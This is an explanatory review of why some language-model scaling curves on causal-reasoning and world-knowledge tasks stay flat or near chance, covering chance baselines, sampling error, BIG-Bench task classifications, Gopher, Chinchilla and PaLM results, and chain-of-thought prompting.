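# Flat scaling curves on causal-reasoning and world-knowledge tasks: whether larger language models rise above chance

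## What a flat scaling curve is and how to tell one from noise

A scaling curve plots language models' scores on a task against the models' scale, meaning their size and amount of training. Many scaling curves rise, but researchers have found flat ones on some tests of causal reasoning and general knowledge. On these tests, larger models did no better than smaller ones, and in some cases no better than random guessing. Flat curves are relevant to the debate over whether greater scale is enough by itself to produce general capability.

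### Models, scale and scores

A language model is a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next in a passage. The model's parameters are the numbers that determine these probabilities. Pretraining adjusts the parameters on a large body of text so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. Language models typically have 100 million to 500 billion parameters and are pretrained on 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens, according to *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies.

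Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists 3.14 × 10²³.

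Within one family of models, parameters and compute tend to grow together, so a scaling curve has much the same shape whichever is on the horizontal axis. This doesn't always hold across families. Chinchilla and Gopher, two DeepMind models, used nearly equal compute, but Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and was trained on about four times as much text. The two models are therefore far apart on a plot against parameters but close together on a plot against compute.

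Most of the early curves come from few-shot prompting. The evaluator gives the model a few solved examples and a new question, then scores the continuation. The model's parameters do not change, so the score reflects pretraining and the wording of the prompt.

Pretraining directly reduces the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct text. This loss falls very regularly with scale, and Wei and colleagues cite scaling curves for it that span more than seven orders of magnitude. Test scores are less regular. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. The other 28 got worse, reversed direction, jumped suddenly, or showed heavy noise or no trend. The 39% applies only to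 that set of models and tasks, and the same paper shows that changing the set-up can alter a task's curve. Later work supports the general finding, however. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes forecasts of task scores as much noisier than forecasts of loss, and according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), better metrics remove only some of the irregularity.

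A model's loss can fall while its answers to a particular set of causal questions stay the same, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text and the model can lower it by predicting names, spelling and style more accurately.

### Two kinds of flatness

Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks in BIG-Bench, a 2022 collection of over 200 language-model tasks, by the shape of their scaling curves. They called a task "flat" only if no model beat random guessing. They put tasks in a separate group if models beat guessing but their scores did not correlate with scale. Below, *flat at chance* means the first pattern and *plateau above chance* means the second. The sorting took some judgement because "near-random" has no agreed threshold. Two of the co-authors did it by hand, and both had to agree before labelling a task *emergent*, which means that small models score at chance and large ones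 clearly above it.

A curve that is flat at chance gives no evidence that any model in the tested range can do the task as posed. It is little help in predicting how larger models will do, because it has no slope to extend. One example is the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. When each question came with one solved example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance up to about 5 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be at fault. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general design with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, later scored above chance.

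A chance score also doesn't prove that a model gets questions right only by luck. Suppose a model reliably answers 30% of yes/no questions correctly, falls for a misleading cue on another 30%, and guesses on the remaining 40%. It gets all of the first group right, none of the second, and on average half of the third, for a score of 30 + 0 + 20 = 50%.

A plateau above chance suggests that something in pretraining helps with the task, but that more of the same pretraining has stopped helping. Suppose a family of models climbs to 68% on yes/no questions and stays there while the models grow tenfold. If they guess whenever they have no better basis for an answer, they have such a basis on 36% of the questions and guess correctly on half of the other 64%. The models may be using a shortcut that works on only a third of the questions, or they may lack something that scale does not supply. The answer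 key may also contain errors or disputed cases, which would put the true ceiling well below 100%. If the ceiling is not an artefact of the test, a plateau above chance is more direct evidence of weak returns to scale than flatness at chance, because models at chance could still improve suddenly at a larger size.

### Where chance lies

To tell the two patterns apart, one has to know what guessing would score. A guesser who is equally likely to pick any of *m* options has a 1/*m* chance of being right, which is 50% with two options and 25% with four. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) proves that this holds however unequal the answer frequencies are, because the guesser is equally likely to pick the right answer whichever option it is. When the number of options varies, the chance level is the average of 1/*m* over the questions, so a test with equal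 numbers of two-option and four-option questions has a chance level of 37.5%. When the model has to write out an answer, such as a sum, the chance level is close to zero.

Unequal answer frequencies do matter for a second baseline, the score from always giving the most common answer. If "no" is correct on 60% of the questions, always answering "no" scores 60%. Guessing at random, with "no" 60% of the time and "yes" 40% of the time, averages 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that scores 58% on this test therefore does better than random guessing but worse than always answering "no". Its curve could climb from 50% to 60% as the models grow only because larger models give the common answer more often. Published charts usually draw only the 1/*m* line.

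Evaluators often try several prompts and report the best result, and the fair comparison is then with the best of several random guessers. Yauney and Mimno calculate that on 100 two-option questions the best of ten random guessers averages 57.5%, compared with 50% for a single guesser. They also ran six models of about 7 billion parameters, compressed to save memory, on 16 BIG-Bench tasks with up to 200 prompts each. Of the 255 best scores that beat the ordinary chance level, 56 failed to beat the best of as many random guessers as there were prompts tried.

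### Sampling error

A test is a sample of the questions that its designers might have asked. A model's true score is the one it would get on an endless supply of similar questions, and the observed score scatters around it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual measure of the scatter for right-or-wrong questions, the standard error:

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

where *p* is the score and *n* the number of questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side.

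The causal-judgement test in BIG-Bench Hard, a 2022 selection of 23 difficult BIG-Bench tasks, has 187 yes/no questions. At a score of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/187), or about 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% margin runs from roughly 43% to 57%. A model with a true score of 55% will usually score within that range, and about one time in twelve it will score below 50%.

The table shows the same calculation for tests of other lengths. The 32-question row matches the length of one BIG-Bench task, "logical arguments", which Wei and colleagues single out as possibly noisy for this reason.

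| Yes/no questions | Standard error at 50% | Score needed to clear the 95% margin | How often a model with a true score of 55% clears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.8 points | 67.3% | 8% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 59.8% | 17% |
| 187 | 3.7 points | 57.2% | 28% |
| 384 | 2.6 points | 55.0% | 50% |
| 780 | 1.8 points | 53.5% | 80% |

A test needs about 780 questions to detect a 5-point gain over chance, by the conventional standard of an 80% probability of detecting a real gain and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

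Comparing two models takes more questions, because both scores carry error. If one model's true score is 50% and the other's is 55%, and their successes are unrelated, the same standard requires about 1,560 questions. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, because the same questions tend to be hard for both and the shared part of the error then cancels. If the two models' results on each question have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement drops back to about 780. In one of his examples, which is close in size to the 187-question case, a test with 198 questions and one answer per question from each model can reliably detect only differences of 13.2 points or more. With ten answers per question, that limit falls to 7.5 points. Smaller differences are common in published rankings. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, re-analysed one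 public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

These figures assume that the questions are independent. Questions that share a passage are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and on one reading-comprehension test Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. The simple formula is also inaccurate on short tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show by simulation that with 100 questions the nominal 95% interval contains the true score only 92.5% of the time. They say each sub-task of a large collection like BIG-Bench needs an error bar based on its own question count, and they recommend either the Wilson interval, which is a standard correction, or a Bayesian interval. The correction is negligible for a score near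 50% on 187 questions, but large for written answers with a chance level near zero. If a model gets 0 out of 20, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval extends to 16%.

Noise can also make a flat curve look as if it rises at the end. The GPT-3 family in Wei and colleagues' list has eight sizes. If all eight models guessed independently on 187 yes/no questions, the best score would average about 55%, and the largest model would score best one time in eight. But a whole curve carries more information than any two of its points. If all eight were guessing, their scores would rise at every step up in size only about once in 40,000 tries, so a steady climb can be real even where no neighbouring pair differs by more than the margin.

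Adding more questions will not help if the models are too similar. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Lourie and colleagues found no trend among models of 20 million to 1 billion parameters. The curve was flat because these models covered too narrow a range of pretraining loss, and another collection with a wider range showed a clearer trend. Accuracy may also be too coarse a measure to show a steady improvement in cross-entropy loss, a possibility discussed in a later section.

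### Four abilities under two names

"Causal reasoning" and "world knowledge" are loose labels, and tests under either one can require quite different things. BIG-Bench alone has separate tasks called "general knowledge", "cause and effect" and "causal judgment", and Wei and colleagues do not assign all three to the same type of curve. Four invented questions about a barn fire show the differences.

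Some questions test the recall of facts, such as *Which gas in the air does a fire need to burn?* The answer, oxygen, appears in many texts, and a model needs only to have retained it.

Some questions test everyday causal knowledge, such as *A barn burned down. Lightning struck the barn. Which of these events led to the other?* General knowledge of what lightning does to wood and straw helps a model answer this, even if no text in its training data mentions this barn.

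A causal-judgement question might read: *Ann is allowed to keep a lantern lit in the barn, but Ben is not. Both leave one burning, and the barn catches fire only because there are two. Did Ben cause the fire?* The correct answer is whatever a typical person would say. The two lanterns contributed equally to the fire, yet many people would name Ben because he broke a rule. The answer key records how people talk about causes and assign blame, and people may disagree about the answer.

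This question tests causal inference. *On hilltops, 4% of barns with a lightning rod burn down, compared with 8% of barns without one. In valleys, the figures are 1% and 2%. Nine in ten barns with rods stand on hilltops, compared with one in ten barns without. Nothing else affects both rods and fires. Would putting a rod on every barn reduce fires?* Barns with rods burn more often overall, 3.7% against 2.6%, because most of them stand on hilltops, where fires are more common. But in either location a rod halves the risk, so the answer is yes. This answer follows from the stated numbers and assumptions, and would be the same if the question were about invented objects.

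## 2020–2022: which BIG-Bench tasks larger models could not lift above chance

### The Word in Context case

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, reports that the model scored 49.4% on Word in Context with 32 solved examples in the prompt. The developers tried several other phrasings of the question, but none produced a strong result. GPT-3 did far better on some of the other tests in SuperGLUE, the set of eight language tests that includes Word in Context. BERT-Large, a much smaller model further trained on SuperGLUE's examples, scored 69.6% on Word in Context.

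GPT-3's developers noticed that the model tended to be weak at comparing two pieces of text, and they offered two tentative explanations. GPT-3 reads from left to right, so its internal representation of a word in the first sentence cannot draw on the second sentence. A bidirectional model such as BERT uses the words on both sides. GPT-3 was also trained only to predict the next token, whereas some other models had a denoising objective, which trains them to restore text with parts missing or scrambled. The developers suggested building a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size.

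The GPT-3 results contained a hint that size might help too. In ANLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, so chance is about 33%. The smaller GPT-3 models scored at about that level, but on the last of the test's three rounds, the 175-billion-parameter model closed almost half the gap between chance and the best published score.

*Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (January 2022) reported results for a still larger left-to-right model, with 530 billion parameters. On Word in Context it scored 48.6% with no solved examples, 51.3% with one, and 58.5% with several. The same paper lists GPT-3 at 48.6% with one example and 55.3% with several. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT-3's 55% came from the development questions, which are open to researchers, and that the gain disappeared on the hidden test set.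 Plotted against model size, the scores would have looked flat up to 530 billion parameters with one example but would have risen modestly with several.

Wei and colleagues found a clearer result with PaLM, whose performance jumped significantly to above chance between the 62B and 540B models, even with one example. PaLM 62B used 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute, slightly less than GPT-3, and PaLM 540B used nearly nine times as much as the 62B model. Both were trained on 780 billion tokens, so more training data cannot explain the jump, and neither had the bidirectional design that GPT-3's developers had proposed.

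PaLM's results show that a left-to-right model can beat chance on Word in Context, but reading direction may still matter. GPT-3's developers had never claimed that such a model would fail at every size. The highest scores still came from models with further training on the task. The Megatron-Turing paper lists one at 77.9%, about 19 points above its own model's best. The models differed in both design and task-specific training, so the gap can't be attributed to architecture alone.

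### Sorting 210 tasks by hand

Wei and colleagues used Word in Context as a historical example of a flat curve that later rose. Their published lists show which of the 210 BIG-Bench tasks had also risen by 2022 and which had not. Counting the names gives these totals:

| Shape of the curve | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth: scores rise predictably with scale | 58 | 28% |
| Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
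| Emergent with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Flat at chance | 45 | 21% |
| Other | 40 | 19% |

LaMDA is a Google model family with up to 137 billion parameters. Of the 40 tasks under "other", 27 had scores above chance that did not correlate with scale, and five had scores that fell as models grew. The remaining eight had too few questions, had incomplete results, or did not fit any description.

A task's place in the lists depended on judgement and on details of the test. TruthfulQA appears among the tasks whose scores were unrelated to scale, although the same paper elsewhere calls truthfulness on that test emergent in Gopher. Scores on "bbq lite" fell with scale, while scores on the similarly named "bbq lite json" rose smoothly. A task about common misconceptions was emergent in English, while a Russian one was flat. A label therefore describes the results of particular models on a particular set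 of questions, in one language and format.

The original BIG-Bench paper had instead rated tasks numerically for "linearity", meaning steady improvement with scale, and "breakthroughness", meaning sudden improvement, according to *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2023). The two approaches agree on some clear cases. Questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts, have high linearity and are on the smooth list, and a modified-arithmetic task has high breakthroughness and is on the emergent list.

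Ye and colleagues also tested whether emergent tasks were harder to predict. They collected 56,143 BIG-Bench results from 51 models and trained a small neural network to predict a score from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of solved examples in the prompt. On held-out results, the network explained 94% of the variance in scores for emergent tasks and 95% for the others. This test was fairly easy because the network had often seen the same task with a similar model or prompt. Much of the variance is also between easy and hard tasks, so the network could do well by learning each task's usual score, without predicting where a curve would turn upwards. When the researchers held out whole model families and whole tasks together, the share of variance explained across all tasks fell to 86%.

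### Where the causal and knowledge tasks fell

The next table shows where Wei and colleagues placed ten tasks that draw on causal reasoning or knowledge of the world.

| BIG-Bench task | What the model has to do | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | Tell which of two events caused the other | Smooth |
| General knowledge | Answer simple factual questions | Smooth |
| Wikidata questions | Complete factual statements | Smooth |
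| Sports understanding | Judge whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible | Emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA |
| Causal judgment | Say whether a typical person would call something a cause | Emergent with PaLM |
| CRASS | Say what would have happened if an event had gone differently | Emergent with PaLM |
| Com2sense | Judge whether an everyday statement makes sense | Flat |
| WinoWhy | Judge a reason given for what a pronoun refers to | Flat |
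| Movie recommendation | Pick a film similar to those in a list | Worse with scale |
| Ruin names | Pick the edit that makes a name funny | Above chance, unrelated to scale |

Only two of these ten causal and knowledge tasks were flat at chance. Larger models steadily improved at recalling facts and at recognising which of two everyday events led to the other. Performance on causal judgment stayed near chance until PaLM. CRASS asks counterfactual questions, but they concern everyday situations and need no calculation from stated probabilities. None of the ten tests causal inference the way the lightning-rod question in the previous section does.

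Ten hand-picked tasks cannot give a reliable proportion, but BIG-Bench's own keywords allow a rough check. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, lists the keyword "causal reasoning" for nine of the 62 multiple-choice tasks it used. Eight of the nine also appear in the lists by Wei and colleagues, where three improve smoothly with scale, two are emergent, two are above chance but unrelated to scale, and one, WinoWhy, is flat. The keyword is loose, since it also covers a task on figures of speech, but these tasks give no sign of general flatness either.

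Evidence against general flatness appeared as early as 2020. In COPA, one of the SuperGLUE tests, a model chooses which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. GPT-3 scored 92.0%, where guessing would give 50%, and the best model with further training on the task scored 94.8%. GPT-3 was therefore close to the best published result on everyday causes and effects, even though it was at chance on word meanings.

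### The same tasks in Gopher and Chinchilla

The labels "emergent with GPT-3 or LaMDA" and "emergent with PaLM" refer to three model families, and DeepMind's models provide a partly independent check. *Scaling Language Models* gives scores for Gopher models at six sizes, each tested with five solved examples in the prompt. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) adds results for Chinchilla, which has fewer parameters than the largest Gopher but was trained on more text. Chance is 50% for causal judgment, sports understanding and WinoWhy, and lower for the other tasks in the table, which have more answer options.

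| Task (score in %) | Gopher 44M | 117M | 417M | 1.4B | 7.1B | 280B | Chinchilla 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 21.2 | 18.2 | 27.3 | 36.4 | 53.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |
| Sports understanding | 52.1 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 50.7 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 71.0 |
| Causal judgment | 51.3 | 49.2 | 47.6 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 50.8 | 57.4 |
| CRASS | 18.2 | 25.0 | 31.8 | 34.1 | 36.4 | 56.8 | 75.0 |
| WinoWhy | 47.5 | 50.6 | 46.8 | 52.1 | 51.9 | 56.8 | 62.5 |
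| Movie recommendation | 39.4 | 32.3 | 36.8 | 34.6 | 34.6 | 50.5 | 75.6 |
| Ruin names | 25.2 | 31.1 | 33.2 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 38.6 | – |

General knowledge and causal judgment fit their labels. Scores on general knowledge more than quadrupled. On causal judgment, the six Gopher models scored between 48% and 54%, and the largest scored lower than the second largest. All six scores are within the 43–57% range that sampling error would produce from random guessing on 187 questions. Chinchilla's 57.4% is at the edge of that range, so it is weak evidence that Chinchilla could do the task.

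Other rows do not match the Gopher and Chinchilla results. Movie recommendation is listed as getting worse with scale, but the largest Gopher model did better than all the smaller ones, and Chinchilla scored 75.6%. WinoWhy is listed as flat for every model, yet Gopher reached 56.8% and Chinchilla 62.5%. Both WinoWhy scores beat random guessing, but without the answer frequencies we can't tell whether they beat always giving the more common answer. On CRASS, Gopher improved at each of the five steps in size. If all six models were guessing, that order would occur on average once in 720 tries. The results look more like a smooth curve than one that stayed at chance until PaLM.

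The ruin names scores also rose with each increase in model size, so "unrelated to scale" is not quite accurate for Gopher. But most of the gain came early. From 1.4 billion to 280 billion parameters, a 200-fold increase, the score rose by less than two points, staying nearly flat at a level above chance.

Differences in prompting may account for some of these conflicts. Wei and colleagues used results with two solved examples rather than five for their main BIG-Bench charts. The model sizes tested also matter. The Gopher family has no model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, and almost two-thirds of its average gain over the 62 tasks, from 34.4% to 54.0%, falls in that gap. A steady climb between those sizes would look the same as a sudden jump.

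*Scaling Language Models* lists scores for 62 BIG-Bench tasks. On 15 of them, including causal judgment, at least one smaller Gopher model scored higher than the 280-billion-parameter model.

### What the flat tasks had in common

Flat curves were most common in categories poorly suited to a text predictor. Wei and colleagues found the largest share in visual reasoning, where 8 of 13 tasks were flat, compared with 45 of 210 tasks overall. Some of the flat tasks present pictures as text, such as handwritten digits drawn with keyboard symbols. Another is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles discussed in a later section. Non-language tasks, repeated interaction, long inputs, computer code and multi-step problems also had large shares of flat tasks.

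Wei and colleagues found no clear trend in which types of task were most likely to emerge. Analogical reasoning, word-sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding had the highest shares of emergent tasks. Causal and logical reasoning did not have particularly high shares.

In the "checkmate in one" task, the model must write a winning chess move. The chance level is near zero, so a flat curve at chance means models almost never succeed.

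DeepMind's *Scaling Language Models* reports that scale made little difference to mathematical reasoning or to tasks that a model must break into steps. For example, scores were flat on "navigate", in which a model must decide whether a series of movements leads back to the starting point. The six Gopher models scored between 48.5% and 51.7% on it. On "formal fallacies", in which a model must decide whether an argument is logically valid, they scored between 50.3% and 51.6%. Chinchilla scored only slightly higher, with 52.6% on "navigate" and 52.1% on "formal fallacies".

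DeepMind scored these questions by computing the probability of each answer option directly after the question and taking the most probable one as the model's choice. The models therefore could not work anything out in writing. For "navigate", the model had to keep track of every movement internally before answering. The flat scores show that larger models did not get better at answering such questions immediately, but this scoring did not test what the same models could do if they wrote out the steps first.

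### Fourteen tasks on which a smaller model did better

Size and training compute did not fully determine whether a model beat chance. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance but the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not. PaLM 62B had fewer parameters and used less training compute than either model, but it was trained on more text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
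|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 62 billion | 780 billion | 12.6 | 2.90 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 674 billion | 4.9 | 5.54 × 10²³ |

The 14 tasks include detecting anachronisms, understanding metaphors, solving logic-grid puzzles and answering questions in Persian. They make up a third of the 42 tasks that emerged with PaLM. Causal judgment and CRASS are not among them, which suggests that PaLM needed its full 540 billion parameters to beat chance on those two.

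Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM 62B's advantage may come from better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from design differences such as splitting numbers into separate digits. They could not say which mattered, because nobody had retrained the models with one difference removed at a time. LaMDA was trained on almost as much text as PaLM 62B, so the amount of text alone is unlikely to explain all 14 cases. Data and size interacted on the Persian questions, where only PaLM models with at least 62 billion parameters rose above chance. PaLM 8B stayed at chance although it was trained on the same number of tokens as PaLM 62B. GPT-3 also stayed at chance, with enough parameters but different training data.

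Comparing Gopher with Chinchilla gives stronger evidence about how the amount of training text affects scores, because both models came from the same developer and used nearly the same compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* reports that Gopher scored 59.3% and Chinchilla 93.1% on a yes/no metaphor task that is one of the 14. Chinchilla also gained 16 points on sports understanding and 25 on movie recommendation. Each of these tests has several hundred questions, so sampling error cannot explain the gains. The 18-point gain on CRASS is less reliable, because the scores are all multiples of 1/44, which suggests that the test has only 44 questions. If so, Chinchilla answered eight more questions correctly than Gopher.

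Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but was trained on more text, did much better on several knowledge tasks, so plotting scores on those tasks against parameters alone would be misleading. Using more text in place of parameters did not help on every task, however. Chinchilla scored 66.2% on detecting dark humour, down from Gopher's 83.1%.

The training objective could also matter, as GPT-3's developers had suspected for Word in Context. Wei and colleagues cite *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), in which researchers used very little extra compute to continue pretraining a language model on a mixture of denoising tasks. The added training produced emergent performance on several BIG-Bench tasks.

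## 2022–2024: chain-of-thought prompting and the causal-judgement test

The flat scores on "navigate" and "formal fallacies" came from models that had to answer immediately. Chain-of-thought prompting lets a model write out intermediate steps first. The evaluator adds these steps to each solved example in the prompt, and the model then tends to write similar steps for the new question.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the method with a school arithmetic question that asks how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt contains a solved example about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. When this example gave only the answer, 11, the model answered 27 to the apple question. When it also showed the steps, 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 =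 11, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, the correct answer.

### Gains by model size

The effect depended heavily on model size. On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, chains changed PaLM's score from 4.9% to 4.1% at 8 billion parameters, from 9.6% to 29.9% at 62 billion, and from 17.9% to 56.9% at 540 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that chains help only at around 100 billion parameters, though this threshold is approximate, since chains had already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. Below 10 billion, chains lowered most models' maths scores because the models wrote fluent but illogical steps.

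"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (2022) predicts that chains of thought help most when a task needs several steps, the model is large and the ordinary scaling curve is relatively flat. This is partly because a low, flat curve leaves room for improvement. PaLM 540B had little room on one set of single-step maths problems, where it scored 94.1% both with and without chains. But a flat curve doesn't guarantee a gain. On AQuA, a set of five-option algebra questions, LaMDA scored between 22% and 26% at every size without chains. Chains lowered its largest model's score from 25.5% to 20.6% and raised PaLM 540B's from 25.2% to 35.8%.

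The next table gives their results on five tests of everyday knowledge and reasoning. Each cell shows the score without chains of thought, then with them. Chance is 20% for CommonsenseQA and 50% for StrategyQA and sports understanding. In date understanding, the model works out a date from a short description. In SayCan, it plans a series of robot actions to fulfil a request.

| Model (scores in %) | Sports understanding | CommonsenseQA | Date understanding | StrategyQA | SayCan |
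|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 420M | 50.0 → 49.7 | 20.1 → 19.2 | 1.9 → 1.6 | 46.4 → 24.9 | 7.5 → 7.5 |
| LaMDA 2B | 49.3 → 57.5 | 20.2 → 19.6 | 8.0 → 6.8 | 52.6 → 45.2 | 8.3 → 8.3 |
| LaMDA 8B | 50.0 → 52.1 | 19.0 → 20.3 | 9.5 → 5.4 | 54.1 → 46.8 | 28.3 → 33.3 |
| LaMDA 68B | 55.2 → 77.5 | 37.0 → 44.1 | 15.5 → 18.6 | 59.6 → 62.2 | 35.0 → 42.5 |
| LaMDA 137B | 59.5 → 85.8 | 53.6 → 57.9 | 21.5 → 26.8 | 62.4 → 65.4 | 43.3 → 46.6 |
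| GPT-3 350M | 33.8 → 41.6 | 14.7 → 15.2 | 4.3 → 0.9 | 20.6 → 0.9 | 12.5 → 0.8 |
| GPT-3 1.3B | 0.0 → 26.9 | 12.0 → 19.2 | 4.0 → 1.4 | 45.8 → 35.7 | 20.8 → 9.2 |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 0.0 → 4.4 | 19.0 → 24.0 | 8.9 → 4.9 | 53.6 → 50.0 | 17.5 → 35.0 |
| GPT-3 175B | 69.6 → 82.4 | 79.5 → 73.5 | 43.8 → 52.1 | 65.9 → 65.4 | 81.7 → 87.5 |
| PaLM 8B | 55.1 → 75.2 | 19.8 → 24.9 | 12.9 → 13.1 | 55.6 → 53.5 | 34.2 → 40.0 |
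| PaLM 62B | 72.1 → 93.6 | 65.4 → 68.1 | 29.8 → 44.7 | 58.4 → 63.4 | 65.8 → 70.0 |
| PaLM 540B | 80.5 → 95.4 | 78.1 → 79.9 | 49.0 → 65.3 | 68.6 → 77.8 | 80.8 → 91.7 |

The GPT-3 models here were probably later versions with extra training to follow instructions, so their scores are not comparable with the 2020 results. Some of the smaller models scored far below chance on yes/no questions, with two scores of zero. The 50% chance level assumes that every question gets a usable "yes" or "no", but the models had to write their answers, and the small ones often failed to produce one that the evaluators could read.

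Chain-of-thought prompting changed scores most on sports understanding. Without it, LaMDA stayed at chance up to 8 billion parameters and reached only 59.5% at 137 billion. Adding it raised the largest model's score to 85.8%. PaLM 540B scored 95.4% with chain-of-thought prompting, compared with 84% for a sports enthusiast working without help. Even PaLM 8B gained 20 points, although it is well below the supposed threshold of 100 billion parameters for such gains. The method helped little on CommonsenseQA, where PaLM 540B gained less than two points and GPT-3 175B lost six.

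### Why written steps can help

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to compute each token. If it answers immediately, it must do all the intermediate work within those layers. If it writes down a step first, that step becomes part of the input for later tokens, so the model can build on the result. A longer chain therefore allows more operations in sequence. Each step is also simpler than the whole problem, so a model is more likely to get 23 − 20 right than to produce the final number of apples directly.

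In the coin-flip task used by Wei and colleagues, a coin starts heads up, several people either flip it or leave it alone, and the model must say whether it is still heads up. Without chain-of-thought prompting, the largest LaMDA model scored 49.0%, about chance. With it, the five LaMDA models scored 49.6%, 55.3%, 55.5%, 83.2% and 99.6%, from smallest to largest. The chain of thought was a count of the flips, followed by a check of whether the total was odd or even. PaLM 540B solved the task without chain-of-thought prompting, so greater scale could also raise accuracy above chance. But ordinary prompting failed when the test questions involved more people than the solved examples.

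A chain might also help simply by giving the model more computation, or by bringing relevant facts into the text. To test the first possibility, the researchers prompted LaMDA 137B to write a row of dots before answering, which adds computation but gives the model no written result to use. The model scored 61.6% on sports understanding, close to the 59.5% without chains and far below the 85.8% with them. To test the second, they had the model write its reasoning after the answer. It scored 63.0%, so the facts had to appear before the answer to be of much use.

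Chain-of-thought prompting helps less when a question depends on a single fact. A model that has learned which gas a fire needs can usually answer straight away, and writing more sentences will not supply the fact if it hasn't. Sports understanding also draws on facts, but a model must combine two of them. In the paper's example, a sentence describes the footballer João Moutinho catching a pass in an American football championship. The chain states which sport he plays, then which sport the championship belongs to, and concludes that the sentence is implausible. The benefit of a chain therefore depends on how many facts a model must combine, which can differ between tasks on the same subject.

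A later review supports this account. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons of answers with and without chains from 110 papers. The average gain from chains was 14.2 points for manipulating symbols, 12.3 for maths and 6.9 for logic. Across all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. The researchers do not count this small rise as a success, because writing a chain uses more computation than answering directly.

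They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern, with little or no gain on CommonsenseQA and other everyday-knowledge tests. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. StrategyQA was a partial exception, with consistent gains in 10 of the 14 models. Its questions, such as whether a pear would sink in water, were designed to require several facts, so the gains fit the explanation for sports understanding.

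To find out which part of a chain of thought helps, Sprague and colleagues had models write a formal plan for each maths or logic problem, for example as a short computer program. Writing a plan and then answering immediately did not produce most of the gain. Models did much better when they worked through the plan step by step, and usually better still when ordinary software carried it out. The main benefit of chains on these problems therefore came from tracking intermediate results.

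### BIG-Bench Hard

Suzgun and colleagues used BIG-Bench Hard to test whether chain-of-thought prompting helps on tasks that earlier models had failed. Its 23 tasks include "sports understanding", "date understanding", "navigate", "formal fallacies", "movie recommendation", "ruin names" and "causal judgement".

In their review, Sprague and colleagues found that BIG-Bench Hard gained more from chain-of-thought prompting than any other dataset outside maths, symbol manipulation and logic. They attribute this to its tasks, which are largely algorithmic, arithmetic or logical despite their varied names. For example, a model can solve "Navigate", which looks like a test of spatial reasoning, by counting the steps taken in each direction. An average gain across BIG-Bench Hard is therefore a poor guide to performance on its causal and knowledge tasks.

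Later models rose above chance on "formal fallacies" even without chains of thought. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked three models from 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Mistral Large 2, to answer without explanation. They scored between about 62% and 70%, compared with 50% to 52% for Gopher and Chinchilla. GPT-4-turbo reached 74% when it first chose suitable reasoning methods from a list and adapted them.

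These newer models differ from the earlier ones in training as well as size, and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its two models. The test questions had also been public since 2022, so some may have appeared in the models' training data. The rise shows that language models can improve at the task, but it can't show how much of the improvement came from scale.

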